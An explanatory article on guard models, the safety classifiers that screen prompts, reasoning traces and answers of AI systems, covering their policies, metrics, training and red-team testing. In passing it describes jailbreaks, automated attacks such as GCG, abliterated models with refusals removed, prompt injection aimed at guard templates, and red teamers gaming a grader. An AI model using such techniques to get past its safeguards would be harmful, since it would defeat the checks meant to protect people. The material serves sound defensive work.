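# Guard models: separate classifiers that filter the inputs and outputs of reasoning systems

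## What a guard model is and what it screens

A guard model is a classifier that reads the text going into or coming out of another AI system and decides whether that text breaks a safety policy. It runs alongside a system that chats or carries out tasks, and other software uses its decision to let the text through or hold it back. Companies and researchers also call guard models guardrail models, safeguard models or safety classifiers. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, uses "guardrails" for the wider system of rules and filters around a product and "guardrail model" for the classifier that judges the text. Artificial Analysis ran the comparison in partnership with NVIDIA, which makes its own guard models.

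Many of the systems that these guards screen are now reasoning models, which are language models that write out intermediate steps, called the reasoning trace, before they give a final answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for one such model, describes a long internal chain of thought in which the model tries different strategies and recognizes its mistakes before it responds to the user. A guard therefore has more text to screen, and either the trace or the final answer can be harmful when the other is not.

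A guard needs a policy, the written rules or list of harm categories that it applies. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) sets out a policy with six categories, including violence and hate, sexual content and criminal planning, and gives guidelines for what counts as unsafe in each. For example, if a person expresses an intent to harm themselves, any reply that doesn't link to health resources is unsafe, even if it is entirely supportive. Some policies also list what is allowed. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) pairs a list of restricted topics, such as purifying restricted chemicals, with a list of permitted ones, such as explaining high-school chemistry, because a guard that learns only the restricted list tends to flag too much.

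Most guards can output their verdict as a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which the guard treats text as unsafe. A lower threshold catches more harmful text but also blocks more harmless text.

### One request, step by step

*TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 5,000 sets of prompt, trace and answer, gives the example of a user who asks a reasoning model how to hide mace, the self-defence spray, from airport security.

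A guard can read the prompt before the main model does. TRACE labels this prompt unsafe, so a good guard flags it, and blocking it early means the main model never has to run. The guard may also read text that the user didn't type. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also runs its checks over files, web search results, stored memory and content from connected services, any of which can trigger a block.

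Suppose the prompt gets through. The model begins its trace, and in the TRACE example the trace explicitly describes ways to conceal the spray. A guard that reads traces should flag this too. Then the model writes its final answer, which refuses to help. A guard that sees only the answer finds a refusal and passes it, and it is right to do so. The correct verdicts on this one request are therefore unsafe for the prompt, unsafe for the trace and safe for the answer, and which of them a product acts on depends on where its developer has put the guard. (Guards are also less accurate on traces, on average, than on prompts or answers, as the 18 that Wu and colleagues tested show.)

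A guard that reads only the output can struggle to judge it, because a reply often makes no sense without its question. "Yes, but use twice as much" could refer to flour or explosives. TRACE therefore gives the guard the prompt alone to judge the prompt, the prompt and trace to judge the trace, and the prompt and answer to judge the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) calls a guard that judges the output together with its prompt an exchange classifier.

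A user's message and the assistant's reply can receive different verdicts. Inan and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to buy a tiger in America and an assistant that suggests stealing one from a zoo. The question is harmless, but the reply falls under criminal planning. Their guard assesses the two messages as separate tasks, with instructions worded to specify whose message to assess. Other guards score both messages in a single call, and many products screen only the input or only the output.

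### What happens after a flag

Other software must act on a guard model's verdict for it to have any effect. The bluntest action is to block. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for developers, explains that when a safety classifier declines a request, the developer's program receives an ordinary response rather than an error. The response is marked as a refusal and usually names the policy area, such as "cyber" or "bio". The block can come before any output or partway through. If it comes partway through, the developer should discard the partial output.

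Another option is to reroute the request to a weaker model. When a biology classifier flags an exchange with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, the system sends the request to Opus 5, a model with less biological capability, which answers instead. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) calls this a fallback. Whether users should know about such interventions became a dispute at launch, because Anthropic had planned to degrade Fable 5's answers on the development of frontier language models without telling them. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes how AI researchers protested and the company backed down a day later. Fortune (2026) reported its promise that flagged requests would "visibly fall back" to the older Opus 4.8.

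A flag can also pause a task or just be recorded. OpenAI runs a monitor on GPT-6 Astra that looks for an agent acting outside its user's instructions. When this monitor pauses a task, users of ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex may have to review the action before work continues, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). The monitor cannot pause some traffic from developers' own programs, but it can still send an alert for a customer's security team to log and investigate. Flags also accumulate, and when an account reaches a set level of biological, chemical or cybersecurity risk, OpenAI may send it to deeper automated review and sometimes to human reviewers, and can restrict, suspend or ban it.

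### How a guard differs from training the model to refuse

The other main way to keep a model from producing harmful text is to train it to refuse. *Safety Context Injection* (2026) describes this training as replacing the parameters θ of the protected model *M*, the numbers that training sets, with new parameters θ′. The same prompt *x* then produces the output *y* = *M*(*x*; θ′) instead of *y* = *M*(*x*; θ). A separate guard leaves θ unchanged and works on *x* and *y*. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* makes the same distinction, classifying post-training as a model-level intervention and monitoring as a deployment-level one.

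Since θ stays fixed, a developer can update the guard alone. Fable 5 went on sale with a classifier that blocked almost all biology queries. Over several weeks that summer, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to allow benign uses, produced new training data from those rules and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Some guards don't need retraining when the rules change. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents a guard that takes the developer's policy as part of its input. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* notes that this lets a team revise its rules quickly. Refusal training costs more to repeat, and it may lag behind new jailbreaks, the prompting tricks that get a model to produce what its safeguards should prevent.

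A guard can also protect a model whose weights its user cannot change. A company that rents a model over the internet has no access to the weights, but it can pass the model's inputs and outputs through a guard. When a model is openly released, however, anyone who downloads the weights can leave the guard out. *MMAligner* (2026), which deals with models that take images as well as text, makes this objection and argues that safety training is more robust because it is part of the model. The objection is fair, but refusal training can also be undone. To collect harmful traces and answers for TRACE, Wu and colleagues used "abliterated" copies of two open models, which had been edited to suppress refusals.

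The best argument for using both a safety-trained model and a guard model is that they fail in different ways. Automated attacks such as GCG and AutoDAN, which *DT-Guard* (2026) cites as the reason for runtime checks, can get a safety-trained model to comply. But the harmful output still has to appear as text, and an output guard can check it. When Sharma and colleagues ran jailbreak attempts against a Claude model on its own, the model refused 14% of them. With classifiers on its input and output, the system refused over 95%.

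How much a second layer adds depends on how often both layers miss the same thing. If a model and its guard each miss one harmful request in ten, and their misses are independent, one in a hundred gets past both. If they miss the same requests, one in ten still gets through and the guard adds nothing. Real systems presumably fall somewhere in between, and an attacker who knows about both layers will look for prompts that defeat both. OpenAI trains Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers for this reason, "to decorrelate our safeguards". Users may not be able to tell which layer stopped them. Anthropic explains that its interface gives a classifier block and the model's own refusal the same marker, and a developer has to check another field to learn which classifier, if any, was responsible.

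### Counting a guard's mistakes

A guard model can flag something safe, which is a false positive, or pass something unsafe, which is a false negative. A day after Fable 5's launch, a reporter for Understanding AI asked it "What is protein?" and the system switched to a weaker model, which was a clear false positive.

Imagine a guard that checks 100 items, 20 of them unsafe, with these results:

| | Guard flags it | Guard passes it | Total |
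|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe items | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Safe items | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

The false positive rate is the share of safe items that the guard flags, here 8 of 80, or 10%. The false negative rate is the share of unsafe items that it passes, 4 of 20, or 20%. Recall is the share of unsafe items that it flags, 16 of 20, or 80%, so recall and the false negative rate add up to 100%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are unsafe, 16 of 24, or about 67%.

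The F1 score combines precision and recall into one number by taking their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The guard in the table has an F1 score of about 73%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two, so it is hard for a guard to get a high F1 by doing well on only one of them. A guard that flagged all 100 items would have perfect recall and 20% precision. The ordinary average of those is 60%, but the F1 score is 33%.

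Precision and F1 also depend on how much of the traffic is unsafe. If the same guard, with its 10% false positive rate and 20% false negative rate, screens 1,000 items of which only 10 are unsafe, it catches 8 of the 10 and wrongly flags 99 of the 990 safe ones. Precision drops to about 7% and F1 to about 14%, even though the guard's error rates haven't changed.

### From comment moderation to guards for reasoning models

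Guard models descend from tools for moderating online content. When chat assistants spread, the obvious tools to reuse were the Perspective API, OpenAI's moderation service and Microsoft's Azure Content Safety. Inan and colleagues at Meta objected that none of these distinguished what a user asks for from what an assistant provides, that each enforced a fixed policy, that developers could not fine-tune them, and that all ran on small models. In December 2023 Meta released Llama Guard, a downloadable language model with 7 billion parameters that took its policy as part of the input. It was built from just 13,997 labelled examples. Aegis, Google's ShieldGemma and WildGuard followed in 2024. Aegis had finer risk categories, and WildGuard detects jailbreaks and refusals as well as harm. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) reports that smaller guards such as DuoGuard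 cost less to run but perform less well. Anthropic published its Constitutional Classifiers in January 2025. PolyGuard, which covers 17 languages, and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard also appeared that year, as did gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October, which reasons about the policy before it decides. Alibaba's YuFeng-XGuard, from 2026, explains its decisions and was trained on 2.8 million examples, about two hundred times as many as Llama Guard. By September 2026 OpenAI was deploying classifiers that check Astra's reasoning and actions while it works.

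## How a guard model reaches a verdict

Many guard models are themselves language models. Given some text, a language model assigns a score to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Llama Guard uses these scores for classification by arranging the text so that the next token should be either "safe" or "unsafe". Many later guards copied this design.

### From template to score

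Inan and colleagues put everything the guard needs into a template with four parts. The first is an instruction to check for unsafe content in either the user's messages or the assistant's. The second is the policy, a numbered list of harm categories with a plain description of what each one forbids and allows. The third is the conversation, and the fourth is the output format. The first line of the output must read "safe" or "unsafe", and an "unsafe" verdict needs a second line with the codes of the violated categories. In one example, an assistant suggests stealing a tiger, and the guard outputs "unsafe" and then "O3", the code for criminal planning.

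Each of the two words is a single token in Llama Guard's vocabulary, so the scores for the first token already contain the verdict. Suppose "unsafe" gets a score of 1.2 and "safe" gets 0.2. The softmax function, the standard way to turn scores into probabilities, raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and takes each result's share of the total:

P(unsafe) = e^1.2 ÷ (e^1.2 + e^0.2) ≈ 3.32 ÷ (3.32 + 1.22) ≈ 0.73

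The probability depends only on the gap between the two scores, so scores of 5.2 and 4.2 would also give 0.73. Equal scores give 0.5, and a gap of 3 gives about 0.95. The guard flags this text if the threshold is 0.5 but passes it if the threshold is 0.8. A developer who simply takes the likelier word is in effect using a threshold of 0.5. The 0.73 may not mean that 73% of such texts are unsafe, so a developer who wants to read it that way has to check it against labelled examples.

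This calculation leaves out every other token in the vocabulary, which is fine only if the guard has learned to give them almost no probability. Llama 2, the model from which Meta built Llama Guard, produced only malformed output when Inan and colleagues tested it without the extra training. Even a trained guard can generate irrelevant text after the first token. *ThinkGuard* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) shows Llama Guard giving the verdict "safe" on a question about misspellings in dictionaries and then generating a fragment of Indian political news. A developer can avoid this problem by reading the score from the first token and stopping there.

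The same template can score one category at a time if the developer lists only that category, but this requires a separate run for each category. The template also places the text of the conversation next to the guard's own instructions, so a user can write text aimed at the guard. Inan and colleagues warn that such prompt injection could alter or bypass the guard's verdict.

A guard model with a classification head reaches a verdict without generating text. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) presents LeanGuard, which starts from an encoder, a model that turns a whole text into a list of numbers instead of continuing it. The head is a small layer that multiplies those numbers by learned weights to get one score per label. LeanGuard has three heads, for whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful and whether the response is a refusal, and it needs only one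 pass over the text for all three. It then applies softmax and the threshold to the scores as before.

Encoders are fast. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) reports that, handling one request at a time, one of its small encoder guards takes 0.019 seconds per request and the 7-billion-parameter WildGuard takes 0.744 seconds. Larger language-model guards still did better on responses and on multilingual text. A head like LeanGuard's also has a fixed set of labels and cannot take a new rule as input, so changing the policy requires new labelled examples and retraining.

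### Fixed categories and policies supplied at run time

The policy in Llama Guard's template is text, so a developer can replace it. Inan and colleagues tested this on prompts that OpenAI had labelled under its own categories. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes precision and recall across all thresholds and has a maximum of 1. Llama Guard scored 0.837 with its original policy and 0.847 with OpenAI's categories in the template. It scored 0.872 when the template also included descriptions and two to four examples of each category, compared with 0.856 for OpenAI's moderation service.

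WildGuard's template has no field for a policy. *Safety Through Reasoning* (Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien, 2025) tested WildGuard on unfamiliar policies, such as a ban on tax advice, and reported an average F1 score of 68.8%, compared with 83.2% on standard safety tests.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which also takes its policy at run time, comes in two versions. According to the model card, *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, the larger has 117 billion parameters, with 5.1 billion active at a time, and fits on a single H100 data-centre graphics chip. The smaller has 21 billion parameters and responds faster. The developer can set the reasoning effort of either to low, medium or high.

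Mozilla.ai's guide *gpt-oss-safeguard* describes one way to run the model. The software puts the policy in the system message, which holds standing instructions, and adds a request to end with the word "VIOLATION" or "SAFE". If it finds neither word in the output, it treats the text as unsafe. The verdict comes without a probability, so the developer has no threshold to adjust and must reword the policy to make the guard stricter or more lenient. In Mozilla.ai's tests, the false positive rate was 10% on XSTest and 44% on OR-Bench, which both contain harmless prompts that look harmful. Those rates depend on both the policy's wording and the model.

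In *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), OpenAI gave the models several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it was right on every policy. The larger guard scored 46.3% and the smaller 43.6%. The general-purpose model gpt-5-thinking scored 43.2%, and gpt-oss-120b, from which OpenAI made the larger guard, scored 32.5%. The safety training helped, but the larger guard still got at least one policy wrong in more than half of the cases.

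OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still beat gpt-oss-safeguard, especially on complex risks. It also says the model is slow and costly to run on all content. OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to choose which content the model's internal counterpart, Safety Reasoner, should assess, and sometimes runs the assessment in the background so the user doesn't have to wait.

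NVIDIA's Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B is much smaller, with 4 billion parameters. Its input contains the user's prompt, the response and the policy, and ends with a tag that switches reasoning on or off. NVIDIA's model card gives the example of a user who asks how to shoplift and an assistant that refuses to help. With reasoning on, the guard first writes that the request falls under illegal activity and that the reply is a refusal. It then labels the prompt harmful and the response unharmful. With reasoning off, it outputs the same two labels straight away.

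Another example on the card replaces the 22 standard categories with a single rule against investment advice. In it, the assistant has told a user to put half their portfolio into Bitcoin. NVIDIA says the fast mode is very effective for the standard categories and the reasoning mode is better for complex or new policies.

### Guards that write out their reasoning

A reasoning-based guard writes an explanation as well as a verdict, usually with the explanation first so that the verdict can draw on it. In *GuardReasoner*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained guards of three sizes to do this, using about 127,000 examples with reasoning written by GPT-4o. Each guard works through the prompt and response step by step, then judges whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful and whether the response is a refusal. The largest, with 8 billion parameters, had an average F1 score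 of 84.1% on 13 benchmarks. Llama Guard 3, made by further training the same general-purpose base model, averaged 63.3%.

The two guards also had different training data, so that gap doesn't measure the value of reasoning alone. Liu and colleagues ran a fairer comparison by training guards from the same base models and source datasets on only the labels. At 1 billion parameters, the label-only guard scored 74.7%, against 81.0% for a guard after its first round of reasoning training. At 8 billion parameters, the scores were 67.5% and 83.3%.

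These are large gains, but the label-only guard looks faulty. It got worse as the base model grew. At 8 billion parameters, it scored well below the 78.9% of another label-only guard trained on just one of the four datasets. Most of the gap was in recognizing refusals, where its F1 was 56.6%, compared with 87.7% for the other guard. A lack of reasoning can't explain the gap, since neither guard reasoned.

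GuardReasoner takes longer to reach a verdict because it writes explanations. The 8-billion-parameter version writes about 260 tokens per query, compared with 17 for the label-only guard, and the average time per query on one H100 rises from 13.9 to 35.8 milliseconds. A model of that size can't write 260 tokens one after another in 36 milliseconds, so the chip must have processed many queries together, and a single user would wait longer than these averages.

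The explanations may be useful in themselves. Liu and colleagues took cases in which GuardReasoner disagreed with a benchmark's label and asked three people to relabel them using its explanations. Under the corrected labels, the largest guard's F1 score on prompts rose from 81.1% to 89.9%. Some of the old labels were probably wrong, but the corrected score is likely too generous, because the reviewers saw GuardReasoner's arguments and looked only at cases that had counted against it. Explanations can also mislead, and OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning can contain invented material, including language that departs from the policy it is supposed to apply. Writing its own reasoning also doesn't make a guard good at judging another model's. *ReasoningShield* (2025) found that GuardReasoner's largest version did worse on reasoning traces than a guard an eighth of its size that had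 trained on traces.

ThinkGuard gives its verdict first, then the violated categories, then a critique explaining the decision. A user who wants only the verdict can stop the output there and avoid waiting for the critique. A language model chooses each token based on the text before it, so the critique cannot change the verdict. If ThinkGuard is more accurate than a label-only guard, the improvement must come from training on critiques.

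Wen and colleagues compared training a guard model with critiques to training it with labels alone, using the same base model, Llama Guard 3, and the same training data. Average F1 was 74.8% with critiques and 72.3% with labels alone. The gain came entirely from two of the four benchmarks, ToxicChat (7.5 points) and WildGuardMix (4.9 points), and label-only training was slightly ahead on the other two. They also trained a version that gave its explanation before its verdict. On the BeaverTails benchmark, with 15,000 training examples, this version was right 78.1% of the time, compared with 81.2% for the version that gave its verdict first. This is a single benchmark, but it is some evidence against the view that a guard model should reason before giving a verdict.

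Sreedhar and colleagues, who work at NVIDIA, made the most detailed comparison. They trained versions of one 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one dataset, with and without reasoning that the model DeepSeek-R1 had written. They also tried shortening this reasoning from about 300 tokens to one sentence of about 15. For a switchable guard, they kept the reasoning in half of the examples, removed it from the rest, and put a tag before each example to indicate the mode. The average F1 scores were as follows:

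| Version of the guard | Standard safety tests | Unfamiliar policies |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 83.2% | 84.5% |
| Full reasoning | 84.1% | 87.8% |
| One sentence of reasoning | 84.1% | 85.4% |
| Switchable, reasoning off | 84.7% | 85.5% |
| Switchable, reasoning on | 84.6% | 86.8% |

The label-only guard took 0.019 seconds per item. Full reasoning added 171% to that time and one sentence added 35%.

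On the standard tests, one sentence of reasoning worked as well as a long trace, and the switchable guard did as well with reasoning turned off. Training with reasoning beat label-only training by only about one point, and a developer can apparently get that gain without having the guard reason at run time.

Full reasoning helped most on unfamiliar policies, and nearly all of that gain came from one benchmark, CoSApien. Its policies can contradict the categories that the guard learned in training, for instance by allowing slurs in a game. F1 on CoSApien rose from 81.8% with labels only to 88.2% with full reasoning, but it rose by only half a point on the other custom-policy benchmark. The full-reasoning guard's CoSApien scores had a standard deviation of two points across runs, so the gain is probably real but its size is uncertain.

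### The dispute over whether guards should reason

Na argues that guard models don't need to reason because moderation is a choice between a few labels, unlike the mathematical and symbolic problems on which step-by-step reasoning has helped most. To test this, Na trained the same 1-billion-parameter Llama model in two ways on the training examples that Liu and colleagues had released. The model scored 81.35% with reasoning and 81.42% with labels alone.

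This contradicts Liu and colleagues, who found that reasoning added about six points at the same size. The two results nearly agree for guards that reason, at 81.0% and 81.35%, but the label-only guard scored 74.7% for Liu and colleagues and 81.4% for Na. Liu and colleagues trained with three passes over the data in batches of 384 examples, while Na made one pass in batches of 16. Nobody has shown which difference matters. But because the label-only guards in *GuardReasoner* behaved strangely at larger sizes, Na's result is more believable, at least for small guards on standard tests.

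Na also claims, on weaker evidence, that reasoning brings no gain at 3 billion parameters. LeanGuard, with 395 million parameters, averaged 82.9%, while the 3-billion-parameter GuardReasoner scored 82.5%. This shows that a small label-only guard can match a much larger reasoning one. But the two guards also differ in architecture and in the data behind their base models, so the result doesn't show what the larger one would have scored without reasoning. Na's comparison also leaves out the 8-billion-parameter GuardReasoner, whose reported average of 84.1% is higher than LeanGuard's.

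Na suggests that reasoning might make no difference because the guard has already decided when it starts to write, and the trace only justifies the decision. Having a reasoning guard write several traces for each input and taking a majority vote changed the final verdict on only about 5% of inputs. Na also trained a simple classifier on the guard's internal activations at the moment of the verdict, then applied it to earlier points in the trace. Its average confidence that the text was harmful was about 0.67 both near the start and at the end.

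The vote is weak evidence for this explanation, because a guard whose reasoning reliably corrected a mistaken first impression would also reach the same verdict every time. The activations are more direct evidence, but an average can stay flat while some cases rise and others fall. A better test would compare, case by case, the verdict a guard gives immediately with the one it gives after reasoning.

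Na estimates that a reasoning guard needs about a hundred times as much computation as LeanGuard. This estimate assumes that the guard rereads the whole input for each token of its reasoning trace. Guards normally run on software that processes the input once and reuses the results, so the real difference can be much smaller. In the measurements by Liu and colleagues, reasoning made a 1-billion-parameter guard about three times slower, from 8.4 to 26.6 milliseconds per query, which still matters for a guard that has to check every message. LeanGuard saves more than that because it is also a smaller model.

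Reasoning before the verdict may also make a guard's scores less useful. Na set the thresholds so that each guard flagged only 1% of harmless texts, which is closer to how companies run guards than the usual F1 test. At that setting, LeanGuard caught 44.8% of the harmful texts and the reasoning guard caught 10.1%. Presumably, once a guard has written in its reasoning that a request is harmful, it is almost certain to give "harmful" as its verdict. Its scores therefore cluster near 0 and 1, and a threshold can no longer separate clear cases from doubtful ones. Some of the gap may have other causes, because this test again compares two different kinds of model.

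*DT-Guard*, from Ant Group, falls between the two camps because it uses reasoning in training but not at run time. The guard outputs the intent (normal, risky or attack), then the harm category, then the safety level. Its developers trained one 4-billion-parameter model in several ways on the same examples and always ran it with reasoning off. Trained on labels alone, it had an F1 score of 85.6%. The score dropped to 82.8% when every training example included reasoning. The developers attribute the drop to the guard having learned to depend on reasoning traces that it could no longer write. When they kept the reasoning for all the ambiguous examples and half of the rest, it scored 86.0%.

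Training with reasoning raised the score by less than half a point over training on labels alone. The finished guard reached 87.8% after more training on hard cases. This extra training also used reasoning, but the developers didn't try it with labels alone, so the reasoning's contribution is unknown. They also never tested the guard with reasoning switched on, so it is unknown whether leaving it out at run time lowers the score. Training on a simple half-and-half mix of examples with and without reasoning lowered the score by 1.6 points here but raised it by 1.5 points in NVIDIA's study. The two teams used different base models and data, and the reason for the difference is unclear.

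For familiar harm categories, comparisons that keep the base model and data the same show gains of a few points at most from reasoning, apart from the doubtful result in *GuardReasoner*. A guard can get these gains from its training, so a developer has little need for reasoning at run time. The case for reasoning is stronger when the policy is new to the guard, although the evidence comes mainly from CoSApien. Na tested only standard benchmarks, but expects reasoning to help with policies that involve several steps, combine rules or require the guard to look something up.

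## How guard models are trained

To train a guard model, developers usually write the policy, gather or generate prompts and replies, label each one under the policy, fine-tune a language model on the labelled examples, and set the threshold. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a narrower task. The starting model can already process language, so the examples only have to teach it what the policy allows and what it prohibits.

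During fine-tuning, the guard gives each example a probability *p* that it is unsafe. A loss function then measures how far *p* is from the label *y*, which is 1 for unsafe text and 0 for safe text. The usual choice is cross-entropy:

L = −[*y* ln *p* + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *p*)]

The training software changes the guard's parameters in small steps that lower the average loss. Suppose the guard gives a text a 0.73 probability of being unsafe. The loss is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31, if the text is labelled unsafe, and −ln 0.27, or about 1.31, if it is labelled safe. Confident mistakes produce much larger losses, and a probability of 0.99 for a text labelled safe gives a loss of about 4.6. This makes wrong labels very damaging, because when a guard is confident and right about a mislabelled example, training pushes it hard in the wrong direction. For guards with more than two labels, the loss is minus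 the logarithm of the probability they gave to the example's assigned label.

Because the loss doesn't determine the threshold, the developer sets it after training by running the guard on fresh examples and deciding how many false positives are tolerable. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for their input and output classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within three limits. On WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, the classifiers could add at most 0.5 percentage points to the false positive rate for longer conversations, and the rate for single questions could be at most 5%. On OR-Bench, a set of harmless but alarming prompts, they could add at most 5 percentage points.

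### Qwen3Guard and its million examples

Alibaba released Qwen3Guard in September 2025 in three sizes, from 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a policy with nine categories, including violence, personal information, copyright violation and politically sensitive topics. One category, jailbreak attempts, applies only to prompts. The training set has more than 1.19 million examples, about 41% prompts and 59% replies.

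To get prompts, the team divided each category into narrower topics, collected a few seed prompts for each, and had language models generate more. It varied the wording by asking for prompts with particular keywords, such as "TNT" and "black powder" for explosives. It also generated pairs of unsafe and safe prompts with the same structure, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", so that the guard wouldn't learn to treat words like "make" as a sign of danger.

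Unsafe replies were harder to get, because models with safety training rarely write them. The team therefore used base models, which have been trained to predict text but not to follow instructions or refuse. It also collected replies with reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's own reasoning models. The team then used a translation model to translate the original material into 15 more languages, and checked the results with software and by reading a random sample. Chinese makes up 27% of the final data and English 22%.

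Several Qwen models voted on each label. The team used a small set of human-labelled examples to guide the voting, and the resulting safety labels had an F1 score above 90% against human labels. To correct remaining errors, the team split the data in half, trained models on one half and used them to correct the labels in the other, with the larger Qwen3-32B as a teacher. Splitting the data helps because a model trained on a wrong label tends to repeat it. For the 4-billion-parameter guard, this cleaning raised average F1 by 0.5 to 1.1 points, depending on the type of text and the guard's strictness setting.

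### A level between safe and unsafe

Qwen3Guard has three verdicts instead of two. "Unsafe" content is harmful in most settings, "safe" content is harmless in most settings, and "controversial" content may be harmful or harmless depending on the context or on whose policy applies. A developer can run the guard in strict mode, which treats controversial content as unsafe, or in loose mode, which treats it as safe.

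The Qwen team added the middle level because public datasets disagree about what is unsafe. WildGuard, for example, fits the labels of the Aegis dataset well but flags too much on OpenAI's moderation dataset. The datasets disagree more about prompts than about replies. The team suggests that some dataset builders allow borderline prompts because they assume the model will answer safely, while others want to block those prompts before they reach the model.

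Few existing examples carried a "controversial" label, so the team had to find them. It had noticed that the mix of safe and unsafe examples in training changes how a guard treats borderline cases. It therefore split the data in half again and trained two guards on one half, one with extra safe examples and one with extra unsafe examples. Both then labelled the other half, and any example on which they disagreed became controversial. The halves then swapped roles. (The technical report contradicts itself on which mix makes a guard stricter, but the method only needs the two guards to differ.)

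The team also trained a 4-billion-parameter guard without the middle level. The table gives F1 scores on three of the seven English prompt benchmarks, and the average over all seven:

| Version of the guard | ToxicChat | OpenAI moderation | Aegis | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 71.1% | 70.2% | 86.1% | 85.8% |
| Three levels, strict mode | 66.2% | 67.9% | 90.9% | 85.6% |
| Three levels, loose mode | 80.9% | 80.2% | 75.3% | 85.1% |

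Choosing the right mode makes a large difference on some benchmarks, about ten points on OpenAI's, but neither mode beats the two-level guard on prompts on average. The Qwen team's published averages use the better mode for each benchmark, which would give 89.4% here, but a developer can get that benefit only by knowing in advance which mode suits their policy. The middle level is therefore best understood as a setting for developers to adjust, not a general improvement in judging prompts. On replies, strict mode beat the two-level guard by about one point on average, with most of the gain coming from a test set of reasoning traces.

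A guard can also score poorly on a test simply because it learned a different policy from the one the test applies. On the Qwen team's own Chinese test of politically sensitive prompts, the largest Qwen3Guard scored 88.6% in strict mode, and the best guard from another developer scored 48.3%. Qwen3Guard had been trained on that category under the test's policy, so the difference in policy probably explains most of the gap.

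### Constitutional Classifiers

In January 2025, Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic had the narrower aim of stopping people from extracting detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They were most concerned about universal jailbreaks, strategies that work on nearly every question in such a field. Someone without expertise would need reliable answers to many questions in a row to make a weapon, so a jailbreak that works only occasionally is much less dangerous.

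They began with a constitution, a written list of restricted and permitted topics. The version for chemical weapons restricts acquiring, producing, formulating and weaponizing the most tightly controlled chemicals, as well as evading export controls and suppliers' checks. It permits ordinary chemistry, such as how soap or batteries work, and unrelated topics, such as making a sandwich. It also permits harmful topics unrelated to chemistry, such as making a fake ID, because this classifier covers only chemical weapons and other safeguards have to handle the rest.

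Anthropic used a "helpful-only" model, trained to follow instructions but not to refuse, to generate questions across the topics on both lists, and then harmful and harmless replies. The developers knew which kind of text they had requested, so each example already had a label. Another model filtered out accidental refusals. The developers then varied the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them, changing the system prompt, wrapping them in known jailbreaks, and combining these changes. For the version that people later attacked, they also used a model to generate new jailbreaks from descriptions of old ones. They also added large pools of harmless questions and replies collected from contractors rather than Anthropic's users.

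Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers with and without examples from the permitted list, keeping the harmless pool in both cases, and found that the examples improved robustness to jailbreaks by more than 40%. They help a classifier catch attacks because they allow a lower threshold. A classifier that gives high scores to ordinary chemistry needs a high threshold to keep false positives down, and a high threshold lets more attacks through. Larger classifiers, more training data and more kinds of variation also helped.

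The input classifier gives its verdict as a next word, as Llama Guard does. The output classifier has a classification head that produces a score after every token, so it can stop a reply partway through. The developers trained it by comparing each score with the label of the whole reply, and added the ordinary loss for predicting text to preserve the model's language ability. During training, they gradually replaced the score at each token with the highest score so far. This matches how the classifier runs, because later scores can't reverse a decision to stop a reply. Predicting the next word was more accurate for both classifiers, but the head made it simpler to check a reply during generation.

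### The red-teaming test of 2025

Anthropic tested a prototype by paying people to attack it, a practice called red teaming. It worked with HackerOne, which runs bug-bounty programmes, and invited 405 people from 800 applications, of whom about 183 actively took part. Participants knew how the system worked and tried to get a guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten questions about weapons of mass destruction, for up to $15,000 per report. A language model graded each answer against answers from a helpful-only model, and an answer passed if it scored at least half as high as those did. For most of the programme, participants could resubmit once after learning which answers had passed.

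Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions, even when Sharma and colleagues required only half the detail of the helpful-only model's answers. Nine reports answered more than six questions at that level of detail. When the researchers required the same detail as the helpful-only model, no report answered more than five questions, and the most successful participant answered six across all their reports.

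Many of the best attacks exploited the grading more than the classifiers. Some participants reworded a question until it seemed harmless, and others got very long answers that scored points because of their length. The answers that passed were probably less useful to an attacker, then, than their scores indicate. But participants had little reason to try for more than half the detail, since that was enough to get paid. One report seemed to answer everything, but Anthropic found that a bug had let up to 128 tokens through after the output classifier flagged the text.

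The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which was too much for a commercial product. Sharma and colleagues then built a second system on the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, with the chemical-weapons constitution, a much longer permitted list and new thresholds. The second system refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts. It raised the refusal rate on 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

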